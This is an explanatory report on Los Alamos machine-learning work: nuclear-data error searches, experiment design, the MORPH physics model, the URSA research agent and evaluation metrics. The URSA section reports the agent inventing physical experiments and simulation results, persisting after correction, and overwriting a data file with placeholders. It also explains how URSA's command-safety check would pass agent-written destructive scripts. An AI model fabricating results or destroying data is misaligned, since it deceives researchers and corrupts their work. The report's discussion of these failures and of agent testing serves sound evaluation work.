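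The team described its search method in a paper by Neudecker, Cabellos and colleagues (2021), in *Informing nuclear physics via machine learning methods with differential and integral experiments*. They simulated 875 criticality experiments and 15 experiments that recorded neutrons leaking from spheres of various materials. For each measurement they calculated a bias,

(E − C) / √(δE² + δC²),

where E is the measured value, C is the simulated one, and δE and δC are their uncertainties. They also calculated how sensitive each simulation was to about 20,000 nuclear-data values, meaning the percentage change in C for a 1 percent change in the value.

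They then trained a random forest to predict the bias from these sensitivities and about 1,000 facts about the experiments, such as the shape of the core. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree gets a random part of the data and repeatedly splits the experiments into groups with similar biases. If simulations tend to go wrong when they depend heavily on one data value, the forest can use that pattern to predict the bias, which suggests that the value may be wrong.

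The team used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find out which inputs the forest relied on. SHAP measures how much an input improves the prediction when it joins a set of other inputs, and averages this over all possible sets. Suppose a prediction improves by 6 points with input A alone, by 4 with B alone and by 8 with both. A adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after B, so its credit is the average, 5. B adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after A, so its credit is 3, and the two credits add up to the full improvement of 8.

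Now suppose A and B always rise and fall together, so that either one alone gives the full 8 points and the other then adds nothing. Each gets a credit of 4, even if only A contributes to the error. A high SHAP value can therefore suggest a cause but does not prove one. Nuclear data contain many such pairs. For example, the chance of fission and the number of neutrons each fission releases always enter the criticality equation as a product, so their effects are hard to distinguish in criticality experiments.

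### What the experts did with the leads

Neudecker and colleagues used the algorithm only to identify suspect data, not to change it. They then compared each suspect quantity with differential experiments and nuclear theory. For plutonium-241, SHAP flagged three fission quantities, and the physicists ruled out two. A more realistic energy spectrum for the released neutrons barely changed the simulations, and the number of neutrons per fission already agreed with direct measurements. That left the fission cross section (the probability of fission), on which past experiments disagreed widely.

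When the researchers replaced the library's cross section with values close to one of those past experiments, the error in simulating the most sensitive benchmark fell from 0.147 percent to 0.004 percent. Improvement on one benchmark is weak evidence because a new error can hide an old one, so they also checked 50 others. The average error there fell only from 0.181 to 0.150 percent, which is within the measurement uncertainty. The cross section is therefore the most likely source of the error, but the tests do not prove it.

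The same approach failed for plutonium-239. Its fission cross section and neutron yield ranked highest on the whole list of suspect data, but differential experiments disagreed by up to 5 percent in one energy range, and nobody had measured some of the scattering there. Theory was too uncertain to resolve the disagreement, so the team concluded that it needed new experiments.

*Opportunities for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Vander Wiel, 2025) reports that EUCLID also tried neural networks and other models, along with a second interpretability method called ALE. The searches found some problems that experts already knew about, which is a useful check, and some new ones. In *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025), Mike Grosskopf, who led the machine-learning work, says the team would ask the data experts why the model had linked certain quantities,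 remove the known red herrings and run it again. This review can rule out a link that makes no physical sense, but it is less help in choosing between two plausible explanations, for which the team needed a measurement.

### Designing and running the experiment

The team chose high-energy ("fast") data for plutonium-239 as its target and looked for the experiment that would teach it most. For a single quantity, the calculation starts from the variance v, which is the square of the present uncertainty. An experiment with sensitivity s and error variance e reduces it to

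v′ = v − s²v² / (s²v + e).

With v = 4, s = 1 and e = 1, the new variance is 0.8. For many quantities at once, v becomes a matrix, and the team ranked designs by "D-optimality", which measures how much an experiment shrinks the volume of still-plausible combinations of values. This criterion works well when errors can compensate for each other. If earlier experiments fix only the sum of two quantities, a new experiment that responds to their difference removes far more of the remaining volume than another measurement of the sum.

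Each candidate design needed a slow simulation, so the team used Bayesian optimization. This method fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts the score of an untried design and the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then picks the next design to simulate by balancing a high predicted score against the chance to learn about unexplored designs. The new result updates the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. EUCLID used a second Gaussian process to predict whether a design could reach criticality, and experts stepped in between rounds. The laboratory later compared its agent software, URSA, with Bayesian optimization.

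The team built two configurations at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center (NCERC) in Nevada, one to let many neutrons escape and one to keep them in. The work ran from late November 2022 to late January 2023. They made six kinds of measurement on each, because measurements that respond differently to fission and scattering can separate errors that criticality alone cannot.

Hutchinson and colleagues report that criticality measurements alone reduced the uncertainty in plutonium-239's fission probability by up to 32 percent, but in scattering by only about 5 percent. With all the reported measurements combined, the reduction reached 21 percent for elastic scattering, in which a neutron bounces off and leaves the nucleus otherwise unchanged, and 31 percent for inelastic scattering, in which the nucleus absorbs some of the neutron's energy. Most of that reduction came from measurements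 of the energy spectrum of the escaping neutrons.

For the Jezebel benchmark, the uncertainty due to nuclear data fell from 0.92 to 0.34 percent, but the gap between simulation and measurement grew from 0.04 to 0.12 percent. The smaller uncertainty does not by itself show that the new data are more accurate, because the formula for v′ does not include the measured result. The larger gap isn't clear evidence against the new data either, because it is well within the remaining uncertainty. Part of the earlier agreement may also have come from errors cancelling, since evaluators have traditionally tuned libraries by hand to match particular experiments.

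Hutterer reports that the data had significantly fewer errors after the adjustment, and that the experiment revealed unknown details of plutonium-239 scattering, including one variable that scientists had overestimated by more than 10 percent. This is the best answer to the worry about SHAP because the evidence came from neutron detectors, not the random forest. It supports the choice to investigate plutonium-239 more than it supports the exact ranking of suspected sources of error.

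Hutterer also writes that these methods could cut the time to produce a new data library from ten years to three. But EUCLID spent three years on one part of the data for one isotope, and a library covers hundreds of isotopes and has to pass international review.

### PARADIGM

The successor project, PARADIGM (PARallel Approach of Differential and InteGral Measurements, project 20240031DR), applies the same approach to a larger part of the process. Its goal is to halve the uncertainty in plutonium-239 data at intermediate neutron energies (1 to 600 kiloelectronvolts), where few good experiments exist.

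In the talk *Designing experiments predicted to significantly reduce uncertainties on a chosen application*, project leader Neudecker (2025) traces the project's comparison between 25 years and three to a 1998 experiment called Zeus. Simulations missed the Zeus result by ten times its uncertainty, and physicists took about 25 years to halve that gap because each round of theory, differential measurement and integral measurement waited for the one before. Neudecker argues that parallel work could have halved it in three years. The comparison therefore rests on one unusually slow case and an estimate of how long parallel work would have taken. Thompson, Grosskopf and Vander Wiel (2026) use a baseline of 20 years for the same process.

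Thompson and colleagues describe how the team chose its experiments. The team started with samples of nuclear data generated from theory, adjusted them to fit past experiments, and then calculated how much each pair of one differential and one integral experiment would reduce the remaining uncertainty. It had 20 differential and 6 integral candidates, or 120 possible pairs, and made its choice within a year. Most of the method is statistics of the kind EUCLID used for design (least-squares fitting, Gaussian processes and D-optimality), though the laboratory describes it as AI selecting experiments.

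The tool recommended two versions of the integral experiment, in which copper would surround the plutonium, and a measurement of how neutrons interact with copper. NCERC's *The Neutron Pulse* (2025) records five weeks of operations for the project. Researchers ran both versions in May 2025 and were still analysing the results in July, according to Cutler, Neudecker and colleagues' *PARADIGM Differential and Integral Experiments Aiming to Reduce 239Pu Nuclear Data Uncertainties* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Finding the best experiment combinations to refine nuclear data* (2025) reported that by the end of July, researchers were also analysing reaction data from the laboratory's own neutron source.

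A calculated reduction of 50 percent would not be enough on its own. Neudecker said in February 2025 that existing integral experiments already brought the figure close to half, "but we don't fully trust them". Vander Wiel gives the example of a plutonium-240 dataset whose errors were reported as much more closely linked than they probably were. A standard adjustment then pushed the fitted curve far from where it belonged, and adding a Gaussian process to allow for unknown errors corrected it. The 2026 paper covers the choice of experiments, so the halving remains a target until the team publishes how the new measurements affected the data.

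## Scientific foundation models, research agents and how they are tested

ArtIMis consists of scientific foundation models, agents, and a framework that tests and evaluates the output of both, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ArtIMis*.

### MORPH, one model for many kinds of physics

A partial differential equation (PDE) links how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. Conventional simulators solve PDEs in many small time steps, which can take days on a supercomputer. MORPH is a neural network that predicts the result of a step directly. Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) credit LDRD project 20250637DI with supporting the work.

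Simulations come in many shapes. One may record gas flowing along a line, another a magnetised fluid filling a cube. Padding them all to the largest shape would waste enormous amounts of storage, since one public collection alone takes up 15 terabytes. MORPH instead rearranges each batch of data, as it loads, into an array with seven dimensions:

(batch, time, field, component, depth, height, width)

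A field is a physical quantity such as density, and its components are the numbers that describe it at one point. Density has one component, and velocity in three dimensions has three. The data for the gas on a line take the shape (b, t, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1024), for three fields with one component each at 1,024 points. The data for the magnetised fluid take the shape (b, t, 3, 3, 64, 64, 64).

The network picks out local patterns in each field, merges the fields into one, and then applies attention, a calculation that combines information from different parts of the grid. Attention takes a lot of computation on large grids. A 512 × 512 grid cut into patches of 8 × 8 points has 4,096 patches, and full attention, which compares each patch with every other, takes about 16.8 million comparisons. MORPH compares each patch only with those in its row and column, which takes about 0.5 million. In one of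 the team's tests, this design used about a third as much computation as full attention and had a third less error, though that version of the network also had about 50% more weights.

MORPH learns a function F that turns the current state X into the next one, so that X(t+1) ≈ F(X(t)). Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and simulated states. To predict further ahead, users feed each prediction back in as the next input, and errors can build up. Some competing models use the last 10 or 16 states rather than just the current one. A conventional simulator needs only one state to start, but a history can help when the data leave out some of the relevant quantities.

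The team released the model in four sizes, with 7, 30, 126 and 480 million weights, and pretrained them on six collections of simulations, five of fluids and one of a chemical reaction. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a new problem. The team adjusted only 77 million weights when fine-tuning the largest model.

Pretraining lowered the 30-million-parameter network's error on five of six new problems, compared with training the same network from scratch. On the sixth, three-dimensional turbulent flow, it raised the error from 0.079 to 0.102. On one two-dimensional flow, a pretrained network further trained on about 256 simulations outperformed one trained from scratch on the full set.

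MORPH's results against other foundation models are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests with its claim that MORPH "matches or surpasses" strong rivals. The team pretrained a small version of MORPH on the same simulations as Poseidon, a model about six times its size, and fine-tuned both on three problems. MORPH's squared error was less than a quarter of Poseidon's on one problem, about the same on another, and ten times higher on the third.

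### Shocks, cracks and real measurements

In March 2026 the team tested MORPH on physics unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Transfer of PDE Foundation Models to Material Dynamics Under Extreme Loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026), which LDRD funded through the same project, used 5,293 simulations of shock waves passing through layered materials and about 200,000 simulations of cracks growing in tungsten. Shock waves and cracks both produce sharp edges, whereas most public training data vary smoothly. The models predicted the last frame of each simulation directly from the first.

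On shocks, the 7-million-weight MORPH had a mean squared error of 0.054, against 0.139 for a 21-million-weight version of Poseidon. Part of MORPH's lead may come from image resolution. Poseidon accepts only 128 × 128 grids, so the researchers shrank each 1,120 × 400 shock image for it, keeping about one point in 27, and enlarged the prediction again before scoring it. The crack images were already 128 × 128, and on those Poseidon was slightly better, with an error of 0.037 against 0.041.

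Pretraining helped much less than it had on fluids. At best it halved the error, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew. On cracks, the pretrained MORPH did worse than the same network trained from scratch at every training size from 4,000 to 64,000 simulations. The crack runs appear to have used 4 × 4 patches where pretraining used 8 × 8, which may have kept the network from using some of what it had learned. But Lawrence hoped that a model trained on enough varied simulations would learn general physics, and pretraining data made up mostly of fluid simulations evidently wasn't varied enough for fracture. Rautela and colleagues recommend adding shock and fracture data to the pretraining set.

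Transfer worked better on a fusion problem. In *PDE foundation model-accelerated inverse estimation of system parameters in inertial confinement fusion*, also funded by LDRD, Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual task and estimated a simulator's settings from its simulated X-ray images and 15 other readings. The pretrained MORPH outperformed the same network trained from scratch, most clearly when only a tenth of the data was available. It explained 97.5 to 99.5 percent of the variation in three settings. The researchers had dropped the simulator's other two settings after a preliminary analysis found that the readings contained very little information about them.

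All of these tests compare simulations with simulations. *Sim+Real* (Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues, October 2026), also under project 20250637DI, used measured flows as well. It covers four fluid systems with both simulations and laboratory measurements. Models are usually trained on plentiful simulations and then fine-tuned on scarce measurements. The alternative, joint training, uses one batch of each for every weight update.

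Sequential training gave the lowest error on real measurements in six of eight comparisons, but its error on simulations was 151 to 609 percent higher than that of a network trained only on simulations. This happens when the weight changes that best fit the measurements worsen the fit to the simulations and nothing in the second stage counteracts this. Joint training had a simulation error 60 to 87 percent lower than sequential training and the best combined score in all eight comparisons.

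The combined score weights simulations and measurements equally, as joint training does, which gave joint training a built-in advantage. However, joint training still scored higher at every weighting tested, from 20:80 to 80:20. Sequential training is usually the better choice for a user who cares only about real flows. Joint training is more attractive when the user also needs a quantity, such as pressure, that only the simulations contain. The researchers ran each comparison once. They trained MORPH from scratch, so the results support its flexible data format but aren't evidence for or against its pretraining.

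*Physics Foundation Models for Efficient Control of Fluid Flows* (Rautela, Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) builds on MORPH but credits a laboratory programme other than LDRD for its funding. The researchers used the pretrained network, unchanged, as the first stage of a controller for a simulated flow. This controller scored about 15, while a conventional one stayed below 5. The score was the flow's energy minus the force applied, and the energy hardly differed between the two, so the gain came almost entirely from applying less force. The researchers did not compare either controller with leaving the flow alone.

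### URSA and its agents

URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, gives a general-purpose language model several roles, each with its own written instructions. Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) list ArtIMis as their affiliation in *URSA*, but the paper has no funding statement, so LDRD support is unconfirmed.

The planning agent drafts a list of steps. A second call to the language model criticises the draft, and the agent revises it until the critic approves or the process reaches a set limit. A third call turns the plan into a structured file with the expected outputs and a test of success for each step. The execution agent works through the file, writing and running code, reading the error messages and trying again. It then summarises its results for the next stage.

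Two other agents supply ideas and information. The research agent searches the web and drafts an answer, which a reviewer can send back. In the hypothesizer agent, one role proposes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third acts as a competitor trying to counter it. The proposer then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. Users can combine the agents in different orders.

Before URSA's execution agent runs a command, the language model is asked in a separate call whether the command is safe, and it answers yes or no. The prompt tells the model to assume that commands running Python or Julia programs are safe "because the files are from a trusted source". But URSA writes many of those programs itself, and the model sees only the command, not the program's contents. The check can stop a dangerous system command, but it does very little to restrict the code that the agent writes.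 A script that deleted a dataset would probably pass.

### The fusion-capsule test

Grosskopf and colleagues tested URSA on the design of a fusion capsule, a small layered sphere that a laser compresses until the fuel inside fuses and releases neutrons. URSA had to choose the dimensions of five layers to maximize the neutron yield, as calculated by a simulator called Helios. The hypothesizer proposed a first design, the execution agent simulated it, and the researchers then asked ten times for a design with a higher yield.

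URSA found near-optimal designs in fewer than 10 simulations. For comparison, Bayesian optimization, the method EUCLID used to choose its experiment, was run five times. Four runs started from 10 spread-out designs, and the best of them needed 37 more simulations to do as well as URSA, or 47 in total. The fifth started from 50 designs and needed 18 more, which makes 68, though the paper gives the total as 65.

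This is a large difference, but the two methods did not start with the same information. URSA's instructions included the full text of a published paper on designing similar capsules and a statement that a yield above 10¹⁷ neutrons should be possible. Bayesian optimization had only the results of its own simulations. URSA's first design released no neutrons, so it didn't simply take the answer from the paper. The test is good evidence that a language model can use the literature to skip most of the blind early search. It doesn't show whether the model also searches better from the same starting point. Starting Bayesian optimization from designs in the literature would help to answer that.

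There were only three URSA runs, each with a different set-up. One used OpenAI's o1 to run the simulations, another used o3, and the last used o3 with an extra sentence encouraging creativity. Because each set-up was run only once, the results can't show how often any of them would succeed. These language models are now well behind the best available, so current ones might do better.

Helios simulates the capsule in one dimension, along its radius, and models it as perfectly round throughout. A real capsule can deform and its layers can mix, which lowers the yield, so a design that performs best in Helios may do poorly in a fuller simulation or an experiment. One-dimensional simulations also take fairly little computing time, so saving 37 of them matters much less than saving 37 three-dimensional ones would. The researchers did not try URSA on three-dimensional simulations.

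### When the agent made up its results

The paper reports failures more openly than most. In one case, the team asked URSA to find metal alloys that stay tough at very low temperatures. The planning agent included steps for making and testing samples, and the execution agent reported that it had completed them with good results, although it had no means of doing either. The researchers repeatedly told URSA that it could not perform physical experiments, but it kept planning and reporting them.

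In another case, the link between URSA and Helios was broken. The execution agent noted the problem, then produced a summary page with a plausible optimization curve and a best design, neither of which came from a simulation. During a separate task, it hit an error reading a data file and overwrote the file with placeholder data in the right format, though the team had a backup.

Grosskopf and colleagues warn that invented results in a long chain of steps are hard to spot and can invalidate everything after them. They recommend running URSA in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible and keeping a log of its actions that does not depend on the language model. URSA can save its progress so that a person can go back and correct its course, but the team did not use this feature in its tests.

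Real experiments may offer some protection against invented results. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that researchers are now connecting ArtIMis to robots that make coin-sized alloy samples and machines that measure their strength, with the measurements going back into the models. An agent would find it harder to invent these measurements than to invent a written claim about them, provided that the data are recorded without passing through the agent.

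### Scoring a predicted crack

The evaluation team at ArtIMis starts from a weakness in mean squared error, the score used in most of the MORPH tests. A model can score well on it while missing cracks, because cracks take up very little of an image. In the simulations in *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026), cracks covered about 2.9 percent of the area, so a model that never predicted a crack would still get about 97 percent of the pixels right.

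The team replaces this score with three measures based on correlation, which is 1 when two images have the same pattern and about 0 when their patterns are unrelated. Zero-lag correlation compares the prediction with the true image without shifting either. The spatial offset is how far the prediction must be shifted to best match the true image, and the maximum correlation is the correlation after that shift.

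Suppose the true image is 128 × 128 pixels and has one straight crack, a pixel wide, from top to bottom. Cracked pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. The table gives the ordinary correlation coefficient between this image and each of four wrong predictions.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Zero-lag correlation | Offset | Maximum correlation | Separate cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shape, three pixels to the side | 0.0156 | −0.01 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
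| No crack | 0.0078 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Right place, but half the true value | 0.0020 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Right place, with a one-pixel gap | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |

Mean squared error ranks the crack shifted by three pixels last, behind a prediction with no crack at all, because the shift produces errors both where the model put the crack and where the crack actually is. The correlation measures show that the model got the shape right and the position slightly wrong, so an engineer can decide whether the shift matters.

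Correlation also misses some errors. It ignores overall size, so a model that halved every pressure in a simulation would still score 1. The one-pixel gap barely changes the score either, even though a part breaks in two only if the crack runs all the way across. To detect such gaps, the team uses topological metrics based on persistent homology, the method behind the laboratory's detector for manipulated images. These metrics count the separate pieces and closed loops in a crack network and track how the counts change as it grows. The counts hardly depend on position, so a crack with the right structure in the wrong place would pass, which is why the two kinds of metric work best together.

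They would have helped in the March 2026 crack test, where both models made most of their errors at crack tips, along thin branches and where branches meet. Those areas determine whether cracks connect. The small difference between 0.037 and 0.041 does not show which model predicted the connections better.

ArtIMis presents these results in a Model Report Card, which starts with a letter grade for senior managers and ends with detailed plots for specialists. Combining different errors into a single grade requires weighting them, and the right weights depend on how the model will be used. For example, a surrogate that places cracks slightly wrong may be fine for ranking materials but useless for deciding where to inspect a part.

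None of these metrics would have detected URSA's failures. They compare a predicted image with a true one, but an agent produces a series of actions, programs, files and claims that usually have no true version to compare against. The made-up optimization curve looked reasonable, but no simulation had run, and only a record of the agent's actions could show that. Testing an agent also means repeating the same task many times, checking whether it stayed within its permissions, and planting faults such as a broken simulator to see whether it reports them. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its framework also covers agents, but the metrics it describes are for models.

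### Risk assessment and the OpenAI study

LDRD project 20250639DI, on AI testing and risk, probably supports some of this evaluation research. Lawrence (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Mission*, listed "Test & Evaluation" and "Risk Assessment" as separate supporting areas of ArtIMis, and the project's subject matches both. The link is an inference, because the MORPH papers that credit LDRD all cite a different project, 20250637DI, and the laboratory does not name a funder in its description of its metrics and report card.

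Tests measure whether a system gives right answers, but assessing risk also requires considering what people could do with those answers. A model that gives accurate help with laboratory biology would do well on a test of scientific skill, and that same accuracy could help someone trying to cause harm.

In July 2024, AIwire's *Happening Now* reported that Los Alamos researchers were working with OpenAI on an evaluation study of biological threats. They planned to measure how much a model that handles speech and images could help people carry out standard tasks in a physical laboratory. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether models could write accurate instructions, which leaves out the practical skill that often decides whether an experiment works. LDRD funding for the study is unconfirmed.
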